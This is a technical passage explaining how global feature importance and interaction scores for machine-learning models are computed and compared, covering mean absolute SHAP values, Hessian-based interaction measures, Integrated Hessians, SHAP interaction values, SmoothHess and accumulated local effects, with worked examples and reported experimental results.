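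Summing first is therefore better for one-hot columns. For a group of distinct features, such as a set of blood tests, the second method can be useful because it measures how much the individual tests contribute, even when their effects offset one another. The order makes no difference if the features' contributions always have the same sign. In the running example, x3 and x4 have a combined score of 0.64 either way.

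Adding the SHAP values of a group of features can also give a different result from treating the group as one player in the Shapley calculation. If a model is the product of three independent features with mean zero, each feature's SHAP value is a third of the product. Adding the values for two of the features gives two-thirds of the product, whereas treating them as a single player gives half.

### Cancelling across time and across cases

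Serramazza and colleagues keep only the parts of a time series selected by both a signed and an absolute ranking. To score a channel, such as one sensor, they first average its attributions over time with the signs kept. They then average across series, taking the absolute value either before or after this second average. Even the ranking by mean absolute value can miss a channel that pushes the prediction up at some moments and down at others, because those contributions have already cancelled within each series.

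The signed ranking also depends on the baseline. One of the baselines is the average of the class means, and the explained sample contains the same number of series from each class where possible. With this baseline, if the model were linear and the same class score were explained for every series, each channel's signed average would be close to zero. The ranking can then be informative only if the classifier is nonlinear or the explained class varies between series.

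They tested the method on artificial data with 20 informative and 20 uninformative channels. They computed attributions with either sampled Shapley values or feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its baseline value. The table includes ECP, an existing method that selects channels by the distance between class averages. Accuracy is the mean over three classifiers retrained on the selected channels.

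| Selection method | Informative channels kept | Uninformative channels kept | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature ablation, class-mean baseline | 19 | 0 | 0.735 |
| Shapley values, class-mean baseline | 9 | 0 | 0.658 |
| Feature ablation, all-zero baseline | 4 | 0 | 0.586 |
| Shapley values, all-zero baseline | 2 | 0 | 0.555 |
| ECP | 12 | 17 | 0.634 |

No version kept an uninformative channel, but three of the four missed more than half of the informative ones. On four real datasets with many channels, the Shapley version with the class-mean baseline discarded 82% of the channels on average and reached a mean accuracy of 0.692, compared with 0.665 using all channels. ECP reached 0.697 but discarded only 65%.

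Selection sometimes reduced accuracy. On recordings of mosquitoes, one classifier's accuracy fell from 0.930 with all time points to 0.843 with only those that the Shapley version kept. Serramazza and colleagues report results only for features that pass both rankings, so their experiments do not show whether the signed or the absolute ranking selects better on its own.

### Units, totals and comparisons between models

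The mean absolute SHAP value is popular partly because it is easy to compute and interpret, and because it is in the units of the output, so changing a feature's units does not affect it.

Shared units let us compare two models of the same outcome on the same population, such as the two fever-and-cough trees. But we can't compare a score of 0.5 in log-odds, the scale on which many classifiers add up evidence, with a score of 0.05 in probability. The score also changes with the spread of the features, so the same model can have different scores in two hospitals.

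*CIMLA* compares scores between models that predict different genes, so it first rescales every gene's activity to mean 0 and variance 1. The SHAP values in each model then add up to predictions on roughly the same scale. According to the paper, the resulting scores are still only roughly comparable, and less so when measurement noise differs between genes. *CIMLA* therefore also ranks the regulators of each gene separately.

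Mean absolute SHAP values do not add up to a meaningful total. *Predicting onward care needs at admission to reduce discharge delay*, a hospital study, lists among the strengths of SHAP that explanations can be consistently aggregated across predictions. This holds for signed values, because completeness makes their averages add up to the average difference from the baseline. The averages of absolute values need not add up to the average absolute difference. In model A, predictions differ from their mean of 20 by 30 on average, but the mean absolute values for fever and cough add up to 40. If an analyst rescales these scores to percentages, "50% of total importance" therefore does not mean half of the variation in the predictions or half of the model's accuracy.

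Okeson and colleagues also object that drawing conclusions about individuals from an average is an ecological fallacy, and that an average can hide a model's harmful behaviour towards a small group, such as older patients. Separate averages for each group would reveal some of these differences, but only for groups the analyst thinks to check.

### Training a model on its mean absolute attributions

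The mean absolute value can also be used in training a model. Erion and colleagues used it in two attribution priors, which are penalties that encourage a model's attributions to follow a chosen pattern. They computed the attributions using expected gradients with baselines from the training data, so signed averages would all have been close to zero.

The first penalty encourages related genes to have similar importance. If mi is the mean absolute attribution of gene i, and Wij is the strength of the connection between genes i and j in a biological network, then

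graph penalty = sum over i and j of Wij·(mi − mj)²

The researchers used the penalty in a neural network that predicts how leukaemia cells respond to drugs, with 30,816 samples from 218 patients and 145 drugs. They tested the network on patients not in the training data. Over ten training runs, the penalty significantly increased the share of variance explained (p = 0.002). A random network with the same number of connections brought no significant improvement (p = 0.23), nor did extra training without the penalty (p = 0.76). These results are good evidence that the biological information helped.

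The most important genes in the penalised network were also significantly associated with 155 known biological pathways, compared with 2 for the ordinary network. This is weaker evidence that the penalised network captures biology better, because the penalty is designed to spread importance among connected genes.

The second penalty encourages a model to rely on few features. It is lower when the Gini coefficient of the mean absolute attributions is higher. The Gini coefficient measures inequality, and is 0 when all features have the same mean absolute attribution and close to 1 when one of many features accounts for almost all of the total. For the four scores in the running example, it is about 0.25, and the maximum for four features is 0.75.

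Erion and colleagues tested this penalty by predicting ten-year survival from 118 features. They trained each network on only 100 patients, tuned it on another 100, and repeated the experiment 200 times. The penalty produced more accurate and sparser models than standard penalties on the network's weights. The improvement in accuracy was smaller over the closest standard alternative, a penalty on the absolute size of all weights, but still clear (p = 0.00003).

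Penalising the sum of the mean absolute attributions did significantly worse in both accuracy and sparsity than applying the Gini penalty to them. The sum falls when all attributions shrink in proportion, which leaves the Gini coefficient unchanged. Applying the Gini penalty to mean absolute gradients instead of expected gradients also did worse. These experiments support expected gradients over plain gradients as the local quantity, but they don't test the mean absolute value against the root mean square, because every attribution penalty used mean absolute values across samples.

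## How are second derivatives averaged into global interaction scores?

Scores for single features do not show whether a feature acts alone or only together with others. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, features x1 and x3 have the same total Sobol index, although the effect of x1 never changes and x3 has no effect when x4 is 0. Scores for pairs of features show this difference. The most direct of these scores average the model's second derivatives over the data.

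### Why a mixed second derivative measures interaction

Two features interact if their joint effect on the output differs from the sum of their separate effects. *Interpretable Artificial Intelligence through the Lens of Feature Interaction* (Tsang, Enouen and Liu, 2021) gives the usual formal definition. Features i and j interact unless the model is a sum of two functions, one that does not use xi and one that does not use xj. By this definition, x1 and x2 interact in sin(x1 + x2), even though the function contains no product.

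If a model is such a sum, differentiating it with respect to xi removes the function without xi, and differentiating the rest with respect to xj leaves 0. For the converse, hold all other features fixed and compare the output at an input with the outputs when one or both features return to reference values x′i and x′j:

f(xi, xj) − f(xi, x′j) − f(x′i, xj) + f(x′i, x′j) = ∫∫ ∂²f/∂xi∂xj

The integral runs from x′i to xi and from x′j to xj. If the mixed derivative is 0 everywhere, the left side is 0, so f(xi, xj) equals f(xi, x′j) + f(x′i, xj) − f(x′i, x′j). Each term in this sum depends on at most one of the two features, so the features don't interact. For x3·x4, the mixed derivative is 1. With reference values of 0 and an input of x3 = 1 and x4 = −2, both sides equal −2.

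Interaction is a property of the model and, as Butler, Feng and Djurić (2025) point out in *Higher-Order Feature Attribution*, differs from correlation between the features in the data. It also depends on the scale of the output. For example, a classifier whose log-odds are x1 + x2 has no interaction on the log-odds scale, but the mixed derivative of its predicted probability p is p·(1 − p)·(1 − 2p), which is 0 only when p is ½.

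Mixed derivatives have units of output per unit of each feature, so comparisons between pairs usually require multiplying by both standard deviations.

### Three averages of the Hessian

Write H for the mixed second derivative of one pair of features. Cui and colleagues define three global scores:

expected absolute Hessian = E[|H|]

absolute expected Hessian = |E[H]|

group expected Hessian = sum over groups of (share of the data in the group)·|mean of H in the group|

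The group score uses k-means clustering to divide the data into M groups of nearby inputs. It equals the absolute expected Hessian when M = 1 and the expected absolute Hessian when each input has its own group. For other values of M, the score lies between these two because positive and negative values of H can cancel within a group but not across groups. Splitting an existing group never lowers the score, but k-means draws new groups for each M, so the score can occasionally fall as M rises.

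In the running example, H is 1 at every input for x3 and x4, so all three scores are 1. They differ if the product is x3·x4² instead. Its mixed derivative is 2·x4, which is positive for half of the population and negative for the other half:

| Score for x3·x4² | Value |
|---|---|
| Absolute expected Hessian | 0 |
| Group expected Hessian, two groups split at x3 = 0 | 0 |
| Group expected Hessian, two groups split at x4 = 0 | 1.60 |
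| Expected absolute Hessian | 1.60 |

Two groups are enough here only if the boundary between them is at x4 = 0, and nothing in K-means favors that boundary. With four independent standard normal features, every direction is equally good for separating two clusters, and the score averages about 0.68 over random directions. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their clustering ignores the interactions and may not be the best choice.

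Tsang and colleagues describe an older global measure, from Friedman and Popescu in 2008, that averages the square of H. For independent standard normal features, the argument that linked squared slopes to Sobol indices also works for pairs:

(mean of H)² ≤ variance of all terms that contain both features ≤ mean of H²

For x3·x4², the limits are 0 and 4. The interaction variance is 2, because the function is the sum of x3, which has no interaction, and x3·(x4² − 1), which has variance 2.

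### False positives and false negatives

The expected absolute Hessian has a serious weakness with trained models, although it seems the safest choice for x3·x4². A network trained on noisy data has small nonzero second derivatives even for pairs that do not interact, and taking absolute values prevents these errors from cancelling. Suppose the errors at 10,000 inputs are independent and normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation s. The expected absolute Hessian is then about 0.80s. Averaging within 11 equal groups before taking absolute values reduces the score to about 0.026s, and using a single group reduces it to about 0.008s. Real networks are smooth, so errors at neighbouring inputs are similar and cancel less than this calculation suggests.

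More groups therefore reduce false negatives, which are real interactions that the score misses, but increase false positives. Cui and colleagues increase M until the ranking of the pairs settles. They compare successive values of M with the distance

Δ² = sum over pairs of (change in score)²·(change in rank)²

A pair contributes to Δ² only if both its score and its rank change. Suppose one pair has the interaction x3·x4² and another has a constant H of 1. With one group the scores are 0 and 1, and with two groups split at x4 = 0 they are 1.60 and 1. The pairs swap ranks, so Δ² is 1.60²·1² + 0 ≈ 2.55. A single Δ² near 0 is weak evidence that M is large enough, since a new boundary in the wrong place also leaves the ranking unchanged. A long run of small values is better evidence.

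Judging whether a score is significant also requires an estimate of its uncertainty. Cui and colleagues use a Bayesian neural network, which has a probability distribution over its weights instead of fixed values. They approximate it with dropout, which randomly switches off units. Each random version of the network gives its own score, and a pair of features counts as interacting if the mean score minus two standard deviations is above 0. A linear regression alongside the network models the main effects, the influence of each feature on its own. Otherwise a small network might use its capacity on these effects and fail to learn the interactions.

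The test gives different results for the averages because none of them can be negative. Suppose the mean of H for a non-interacting pair is normally distributed around 0 across versions of the network, with standard deviation s. Its absolute value then has mean 0.80s and standard deviation 0.60s, so the interval runs from −0.41s to 2.00s and includes 0. The mean of |H| over thousands of inputs is always clearly positive and can vary much less relative to its size, so its interval may exclude 0 even when there is no interaction.

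### How the three averages performed

Cui and colleagues first simulated data with eight features, in which seven of the 28 possible pairs interacted. They used 20,000 training examples and chose M = 11. Over 100 datasets, the group score separated real from false interactions best. The absolute expected Hessian missed two of the seven interactions, including one of the strongest, because their positive and negative parts cancelled. The expected absolute Hessian did not reject any false interactions.

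They also varied the amount of noise and compared the group score with three other methods: SHAP interaction scores, a Lasso regression on all pairwise products, and Neural Interaction Detection, which identifies features connected by large network weights. On average, the group score ranked the real interactions highest at a given noise level. It came close to a regression given their correct mathematical forms. SHAP did well on most interactions but failed to detect two. The SHAP and Lasso scores came from models other than the neural network, so the comparison tests the models as well as the scores.

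To measure false positives on real features, the researchers shuffled the target variable 500 times in each of three public datasets. Shuffling destroys every real relationship between the features and the target, so any significant interaction is a false positive. They used 10, 9 and 15 groups for the three datasets.

| False-positive rate | California housing prices | Bike sharing | Energy efficiency of buildings |
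|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute expected Hessian | 0.015 | 0.017 | 0.013 |
| Group expected Hessian | 0.097 | 0.042 | 0.051 |
| Expected absolute Hessian | 1.000 | 0.210 | 0.089 |

The target rate is about 5%. The group score's rate is close to that on two datasets but almost twice as high on the housing data. On the same data, every false interaction was significant under the expected absolute Hessian.

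The signed average has the lowest false-positive rates, but it cannot detect the interaction between working day and hour in the bike data. Peak hours differ between working days and other days, so the effect of a working day rises and falls over the day. If all hours are equally common, the rises and falls cancel in the average slope of this effect, which depends only on the effect's values at the first and last hours.

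In another experiment, the researchers added one artificial interaction at a time (a product, an exponential or a division) to the real targets. They used only the absolute expected Hessian, to avoid choosing M each time. It was the best or joint-best method at ranking the added interaction on the housing and bike data. SHAP did well on the simplest interaction, and both SHAP and Lasso did better than the expected Hessian on the energy data, which has only about 600 examples, too few to train a good network.

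Cui and colleagues regard these results as a lower bound on what the group score can achieve. This does not follow for rankings, because more groups would raise the scores of both the added interaction and the false pairs that compete with it.

In the original housing data, the interaction between total rooms and population had the highest score, 1.53, with an interval from 0.03 to 3.03. Longitude and latitude came second with 0.90, but this score was more certain, with an interval from 0.24 to 1.56.

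The method also works on a network's hidden units. Cui and colleagues placed pairs of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset side by side and trained a network to recognise one combination, such as 7 on the left and 0 on the right. They then showed the network single digits on the left or right of an otherwise blank image, and labelled each unit in a late layer with the digit and position that activated it most. The strongest interaction was between a unit for "7 on the left" and a unit for "0 on the right". A second network, trained to recognise 5 and 3, gave the corresponding result. These are favourable examples, and other interactions were harder to interpret. In the first network, for example, the second-strongest interaction was between two units that both responded most to a 7 on the left.

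### Does a more accurate model give more accurate scores?

Cui and colleagues state two properties of the group score for models and true functions that are Lipschitz, meaning their slopes have an upper limit. First, the total error in the interaction scores is at most a constant times the model's prediction error. Second, improving the calibration of the predictions can make the uncertainty of the scores as well calibrated as desired. These properties would be valuable because analysts can measure prediction error but rarely know the true interactions.

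For the signed average, the claim about error is easy to verify when the features are independent and standard normal. Applying Stein's lemma twice gives

E[∂²f/∂x3∂x4] = E[f(X)·x3·x4]

If a learned model g differs from f, the error in the signed average is the mean of (g − f)·x3·x4. This error can't exceed the root mean square of g − f, because x3·x4 has a mean square of 1. The formula also shows that, for such features, the signed average is the coefficient of x3·x4 in a regression on the features and their products.

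Limiting a model's slopes does not guarantee that an accurate model will have an accurate expected absolute Hessian. Suppose the true function is 0 and the model has learned ε·sin(x3/ε)·sin(x4/ε). The model is never wrong by more than ε, and its slopes for x3 and x4 never exceed 1. But its mixed derivative is cos(x3/ε)·cos(x4/ε)/ε, whose mean absolute value is about 0.4/ε. With ε = 0.01, the predictions are nearly perfect, but the score is about 40 instead of 0. A guarantee for this score would also need a limit on how rapidly the model can oscillate. Tsang and colleagues raise the more practical question of whether current training methods can make a Bayesian network accurate enough.

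### Integrated Hessians

Every average of H misses interactions if the model is flat wherever there are data. Janizek and colleagues illustrate this with a network that computes exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 if exactly one of two binary features is 1, and 0 otherwise. The network is saturated at all four possible inputs, so the second derivatives there are 0, but the double difference between (0, 0) and (1, 1) is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, a strong negative interaction.

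Integrated gradients solves the same problem for slopes by following a line from a baseline x′ to the input x. Integrated Hessians applies integrated gradients twice. The first application gives the attribution φi(x) of feature i. This attribution is itself a function of the input, so a second application can divide it among all the features. The share that goes to feature j is

Γij = (xi − x′i)·(xj − x′j)·∫₀¹∫₀¹ αβ·∂²f/∂xi∂xj(x′ + αβ·(x − x′)) dα dβ

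The factor α appears because changing xj moves a point on the first line by only a fraction α of that change. The factor β appears because the second line starts at the baseline, so at a fraction β of the way along it, feature i has covered only that fraction of its distance.

When j = i, the formula has an extra term, since φi also contains the factor xi − x′i, which has a slope of its own:

Γii = (xi − x′i)·∫∫ ∂f/∂xi + (xi − x′i)²·∫∫ αβ·∂²f/∂xi²

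Both derivatives are again those at x′ + αβ·(x − x′).

Completeness holds at both levels. For each feature i, the values Γij over all j sum to the attribution φi, and all the values together sum to f(x) − f(x′). For the term x3·x4 with an all-zero baseline, the double integral of αβ is ¼, so Γ34 and Γ43 are both x3·x4/4. The attribution of x3 is x3·x4/2, so the self term Γ33 is the remaining x3·x4/4, and Γ44 is the same.

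Expected Hessians averages these values over many baselines, just as expected gradients averages integrated gradients. In the running example, with standard normal baselines, each of the four values again averages x3·x4/4.

Unlike single-feature attributions, signed interaction scores need not average to zero. Swapping the input and the baseline reverses the sign of xi − x′i, so expected gradients attributions average to zero, but it leaves the sign of (xi − x′i)·(xj − x′j) unchanged. If x3 and x4 have correlation ρ, the signed average of Γ34 over the population is ρ/2, while that of Γ33 is −ρ/2. A nonzero average can therefore reflect correlation in the data as well as the model's interaction. For global rankings, Janizek and colleagues use the mean absolute value.

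Pair scores alone cannot distinguish a triple product from three separate pairwise interactions, because all three pairs have nonzero mixed derivatives in either case. Butler and colleagues score larger groups of features by applying integrated gradients three or more times. They fitted a smooth statistical model to 500 noisy samples of 3·x1·x2·x3 + x4 + x5 + x5·x6 + x6·x7·x8 and recovered the expected pattern of interactions.

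### Tests of Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues adapted the remove and retrain benchmark. They simulated ten standard normal features and a target that summed 20 pairwise interactions with different weights. After an interaction method ranked the interactions, they multiplied the top-ranked ones in the target by random noise, one after another, and retrained the network each time. The error rises faster when the ranking is better. They repeated the test for five kinds of interaction: products, maxima, minima, the cosine of a sum, and the hyperbolic tangent of a sum.

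Integrated Hessians did better than the input Hessian, Neural Interaction Detection and contextual decomposition. According to the paper's main text, it also did better than the Shapley interaction index, but in the appendix a sampled version of this index did equally well. The clearest advantage of Integrated Hessians over the index is speed. For 1,000 inputs with 500 features, the sampled index would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours.

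A smaller test with five features compares global and local accuracy. The researchers trained networks on sums of all ten pairwise interactions and measured the rank correlation between the estimated and true interactions. To measure global accuracy, they first averaged the absolute values of the interactions over all inputs.

| Method | Products, global | Products, local | Maxima and minima, global | Maxima and minima, local |
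|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 1.000 | 0.991 | 1.000 | 0.313 |
| Shapley interaction index | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.000 | 0.271 |
| Input Hessian | 1.000 | 0.008 | 1.000 | −0.086 |

The plain Hessian was useless for single inputs but ranked the pairs perfectly after averaging. For a term such as 10·x1·x2, the second derivative is 10 at every input, whatever the sign and size of the term's contribution. It therefore can't show how the contribution varies between inputs, but it is the right quantity for a global ranking. These data give no reason to prefer the more complicated method for global scores, but they are an easy case, because the networks predicted almost perfectly and the features often took values where the models were not flat.

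Janizek and colleagues also applied their method to a model of how leukaemia cells respond to pairs of drugs. They found a strong negative interaction between venetoclax and artemisinin, which agreed with external data (p = 0.0002). The interaction tended to be more negative in patients with higher activity in one group of cancer genes, a difference that a single global average would not show.

### SHAP interaction values

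SHAP interaction values use double differences instead of derivatives. As before, let v(S) be the model's output when only the features in S are known. Lundberg and colleagues measure the interaction of i and j, given S, as

∇ij(S) = v(S with i and j) − v(S with i) − v(S with j) + v(S)

They average this quantity over all sets S of the other features, using the weights of the Shapley interaction index, and split the result equally between Φij and Φji. The main effect Φii is the SHAP value φi minus the sum of Φij over all other features j. All the values therefore add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, as in Integrated Hessians.

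For x3·x4 with an all-zero baseline, ∇34(S) is x3·x4 for every S. The two interaction values are x3·x4/2 each, which accounts for the whole SHAP value of each feature and leaves main effects of 0. Integrated Hessians, in contrast, puts half of the product into self terms. The table gives each method's division of a pure interaction as shares of the total:

| Function | Method | Self term of x3 | Self term of x4 | Pair, both entries together |
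|---|---|---|---|---|
| x3·x4 | SHAP interaction values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x3·x4 | Integrated Hessians | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| x3·x4² | SHAP interaction values | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| x3·x4² | Integrated Hessians | 1/9 | 4/9 | 4/9 |

With an all-zero baseline, neither feature in these products has any effect while the other is 0, yet Janizek and colleagues call the self term a main effect. The leakage comes from applying integrated gradients twice. If it gives a share p of a product to one feature and 1 − p to the other, the second application gives p² and (1 − p)² to the self terms, leaving 2·p·(1 − p) for the pair, which is at most half of the product.

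In *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026) trace the leakage to both features varying together in the second step. They instead keep feature i at its actual value and use the Shapley value to divide its attribution among the other features. Feature i's individual effect is its attribution when all the others are at the baseline. For x3·x4², this effect is 0 for both features. With integrated gradients as the underlying method, x4 contributes a third of the product to the attribution of x3, and x3 contributes two-thirds to the attribution of x4. The results depend on direction and add up to the original attributions. An exact calculation needs the attribution for every set of known features, so models with many features require sampling.

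Leakage also affects SHAP interaction values. For a product of three features with an all-zero baseline, each of the six interaction values is a quarter of the product. Each feature's SHAP value is a third of the product, so its main effect is 1/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = −1/6 of the product, even though no feature has an effect on its own. Main effects in SHAP plots can therefore include parts of higher-order interactions.

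The choice of background also changes how much of a term is counted as interaction. With standard normal baselines instead of zeros, x3·x4² has a main effect equal to x3, because the mean of x4² is 1, and a total interaction of x3·(x4² − 1). The Hessian is computed without a baseline, so its averages depend only on the distribution of the points being explained.

For tree ensembles, Lundberg and colleagues compute a feature's interaction values with another feature by running their fast SHAP algorithm twice, once with the other feature present and once with it absent. Without such a shortcut, the calculation can be impractical. In later work, they estimated that general-purpose sampling methods would need almost 2 days of processor time to explain a kidney disease dataset precisely with ordinary SHAP values, and over 3 years with interaction values.

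### Networks with zero second derivatives

Many neural networks use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which outputs max(0, z). The output of such a network is made of linear pieces joined at kinks, so its second derivatives are 0 almost everywhere. For example, the function max(0, x3 + x4) contains an interaction, because its double difference at (1, −1) with reference values of 0 is 0 − 1 − 0 + 0 = −1. But its second derivatives are 0 everywhere except on the line x3 + x4 = 0, where the data almost never fall. All three averages of Cui and colleagues are therefore 0, as are Integrated Hessians values for the pair.

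Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU in the trained network with softplus, a smooth function that approximates it:

softplus(z) = log(1 + exp(β·z))/β

A larger β gives a closer approximation but concentrates the curvature in a narrower band around the kink. For max(0, x3 + x4) with standard normal features, the average second derivative after the replacement is about 0.28 for any large β. With β = 1,000, however, only about 0.3% of inputs contribute noticeably, so about three inputs in a sample of 1,000 would determine the whole score. A smaller β makes the smoothed network differ more from the original, but it spreads the curvature over more inputs, and Janizek and colleagues show that it also reduces the number of points needed to approximate the integrals.

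Torop, Masoomi and colleagues (2023), in *SmoothHess*, smooth the network's output instead of its individual units. They average the output over normally distributed noise around an input and take the second derivative of this average. The order matters. Averaging the second derivatives of a ReLU network over the noise gives 0, whereas the average output is a smooth function with curvature of its own. A variant of Stein's lemma gives this curvature from slopes alone:

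SmoothHess for i and j at x = E[δi·∂f/∂xj(x + δ)]/σ²

The noise δ has standard deviation σ for every feature. The analyst draws many values of δ, computes the slopes at x + δ, multiplies and averages. At the input 0 with σ = 1, the formula gives 0.28 for max(0, x3 + x4), the same as for softplus, and it doesn't require any input to lie close to the kink. This noise has the same distribution as the standard normal population, so the result is also a global score, equivalent to a signed average Hessian for a ReLU network.

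Torop and colleagues tested both remedies, SmoothHess and softplus, on a network that had memorised the function K·x1·x2, with K equal to 5, 3, 12 and −10 in the four quadrants. At the origin, SmoothHess gave about 2.5, the mean of the four values, for all but the smallest amounts of noise. Softplus gave this value only for a narrow range of β, because smoothing every internal unit does not weight the surroundings of an input evenly. Although 2.5 is the correct mean, it does not show that the interaction changes sign between quadrants. The mean absolute value is 7.5, which a group score with one group per quadrant would recover. Averaging over noise with a large σ, like averaging over too large a group, can therefore cancel interactions of opposite sign.

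They also used each method's slopes and second derivatives to build quadratic approximations of image classifiers around single inputs. SmoothHess had the lowest error in all 18 combinations of dataset, output and neighbourhood size. For class scores on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and a neighbourhood of radius 0.5, its mean squared error was 0.022, compared with 0.033 for Softplus and 0.086 for SmoothHess's slopes alone. This is good evidence that SmoothHess describes a network's local behaviour more accurately, though the test does not measure whether it ranks pairs of features correctly.

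Recent work on images uses second derivatives more sparingly. In *H-Sets*, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues (2026) found that softplus produced noisy interaction patterns and replaced it with a different smooth function. They use the Hessian only to find groups of interacting pixels. They then score each group with first derivatives along a path from a baseline, because second derivatives can vanish where a network is saturated. Their rule selects pairs whose second derivative is above a positive threshold, so as written it would ignore the strong negative interaction in XOR even if the network were not saturated.

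## What can be reported when an effect changes sign across the data?

A mixed second derivative shows that the effect of one feature depends on another, but the analyst still has to describe the effect itself. In the running example, f = x1 + x2² + x3·x4, the slope of x3 is x4, which is positive for half of the population and negative for the other half. The average slope is 0, which describes most inputs poorly.

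*Decomposing Global Feature Effects Based on Feature Interactions* (Herbinger, Wright and colleagues, 2023) calls this loss of information "aggregation bias" and notes that interactions usually cause it. Partial dependence plots have the same problem. An individual curve shows how the prediction for one row changes as one feature varies and the others stay fixed. The partial dependence curve averages these curves over all rows. For x3, the individual curves are straight lines with slope x4, up to a constant, and their average is flat.

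A low ratio r between the signed and absolute averages shows that the sign changes, but not where. If the analyst knows that x4 is responsible, it is enough to report that the mean slope of x3 is 0.80 where x4 is positive and −0.80 where x4 is negative. Finding such a condition is harder in a model with dozens of features.

### Averaging at each value of the feature

For x2, whose slope depends only on x2 itself, a curve over x2 shows the whole effect. Accumulated local effects (ALE), which Apley and Zhu introduced in 2020, produce such a curve by averaging the slope at each value of the feature and then integrating:

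ALEj(x) = ∫ E[∂f/∂xj | Xj = z] dz, from the lowest value of the feature up to x

The practical algorithm replaces slopes with differences, so it also works for decision trees:

1. Divide the feature's range into intervals that contain about the same number of rows.
2. For each row in an interval, predict with the feature at the upper end and at the lower end of the interval, leave the other features unchanged, and subtract.
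3. Average the differences within each interval.
4. Add up the averages from left to right, then shift the curve so that its mean over the data is 0.

ALE changes each row's feature value only within that row's interval, so it avoids most of the unrealistic combinations that partial dependence creates when features are correlated. In the running example, the average slope for x2 at z is 2z, and the ALE curve is x2² − 1. For x3, the average slope is 0 everywhere, so the ALE and partial dependence curves are both flat. If x3 and x4 had a correlation of 0.8, the average slope for x3 would be 0.8z and the ALE curve would be 0.4·(x3² − 1), while the partial dependence curve would stay flat.

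*Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) turns these curves into two scores. The main-effect importance is the variance of the ALE curve. The total-effect importance skips the averaging in step 3 and links one difference from each interval into a path. This gives many curves, and the score is the variance over both the curves and the feature's values. One version builds the paths by rank, linking the smallest difference in every interval into one path, the second smallest into the next, and so on. For x3, this version gives straight lines through the origin whose slopes are the possible values of x4.

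| Score | x1 | x2 | x3 | x4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gradient | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE main-effect importance | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| ALE total-effect importance | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The difference between the two importances distinguishes x3, which acts only through an interaction, from x2, which has a curved effect of its own. The total-effect importance here equals the unnormalised total Sobol index, but the two differ when features are correlated. In a linear model where x1 has coefficient β1, the ALE importance of x1 is always β1². If x1 has correlation ρ with one other feature, its total Sobol index is β1²·(1 − ρ²), which approaches zero when the two features are near duplicates.

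Zhu and Apley fitted a neural network to the logarithm of hourly bike rentals, using 17,333 hours of data and ten features. The working-day feature ranked fifth by main-effect importance (0.090) but second by total-effect importance (0.561), where both measures are square roots in the units of the output. It ranked fourth by the root mean square of its SHAP values. Plots for pairs of features showed that it interacted most strongly with the hour, and the signed average Hessian cannot detect this interaction.

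Ranking the differences works less well for models with jagged predictions, because it puts all the lowest random errors in one path and all the highest in another. Another version of the score avoids this by building paths through rows with similar values of the other features. In a random forest with a known target, one feature had no interactions, so its total-effect importance should be close to its main-effect importance of 1.22. It was 1.77 with ranked paths and 1.24 with paths through similar rows.

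The ALE scores were also steadier than SHAP when features were strongly correlated. Zhu and Apley trained 100 neural networks on small samples in which two features were nearly equal and should have had similar importance. In the worst case for SHAP, the two features' root-mean-square values were 0.689 and 0.005, while in the worst case for ALE, their scores were 0.202 and 0.379. ALE was also faster. On a laptop, each ALE score took at most about three seconds per feature, compared with 12 to 40 minutes for SHAP values from a general-purpose sampling method.

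### Averaging at each level of the prediction

An insurer may care less about how the effect of age varies with age than about which features drive the highest predicted losses. Merz, Richman and colleagues (2021), in *Interpreting Deep Learning Models with Marginal Attribution by Conditioning on Quantiles*, average over inputs that share a prediction instead of a feature value. Their method, MACQ, multiplies each feature by its slope and averages the product at a chosen quantile of the predictions:

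Sj(α) = E[Xj·∂f/∂xj | f(X) = the α-quantile of f(X)]

With α = 0.95, for example, the average covers inputs whose prediction is at the 95th percentile or, in a finite dataset, close to it. The formula comes from finance, where it gives the sensitivity of value-at-risk, a high quantile of a portfolio's losses. Sj(α) is the rate at which the α-quantile of the predictions changes when every value of feature j grows by a small percentage.

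Suppose the prediction is just the product x3·x4. The slope for x3 is x4, so x3 times its slope equals the prediction. The population average is 0, but the MACQ score for x3 is 2 where the prediction is 2, and −2 where the prediction is −2. MACQ therefore shows that x3 contributes to both extremes. It does not show the direction of the effect, because a prediction of 2 is equally likely to occur when x3 and x4 are both positive, where the slope is positive, as when both are negative, where the slope is negative.

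Where the prediction is 2, the scores for x3 and x4 add up to 4, because each feature receives the whole product. Merz and colleagues correct for this by adding second derivatives, which also measure interaction strength. They also search for a good reference point, because multiplying by Xj measures each feature from zero, which may not be sensible.

### Splitting the input space

An analyst can also look for regions in which a feature has nearly the same effect on every row. Herbinger, Bischl and Casalicchio (2022), in *REPID*, do this for one feature at a time with a decision tree. They compute each row's individual curve on a grid of values and subtract the curve's own mean, which leaves a centred curve h. The spread within a region A is

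R(A) = sum over grid points x and rows i in A of (hi(x) − mean of h(x) in A)²

The algorithm tries every threshold on every other feature and chooses the split with the smallest total R(left) + R(right). It then repeats the search within each part. Centring removes differences in height between the curves, so R depends only on interactions with the feature of interest. In the running example, all the centred curves for x2 are identical, so R is 0 and no split can reduce it, even though the slope of x2 changes sign.

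For x3, the best first split is at x4 = 0:

| Number of regions | Boundaries on x4 | Mean slope of x3 in each region | Spread removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | 0 | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | −0.80, 0.80 | 64% |
| 4 | −0.98, 0, 0.98 | −1.51, −0.45, 0.45, 1.51 | 88% |

No finite number of regions removes all the spread, because the slope of x3 varies continuously with x4. Trees do better when the slope switches between a few fixed values. In a simulation for REPID, the slope of x2 was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on a binary feature x3 and the sign of x1. The first split, on x3, removed 83.5% of the spread in a random forest's curves. Splitting both halves on x1 brought the total to 97.5%.

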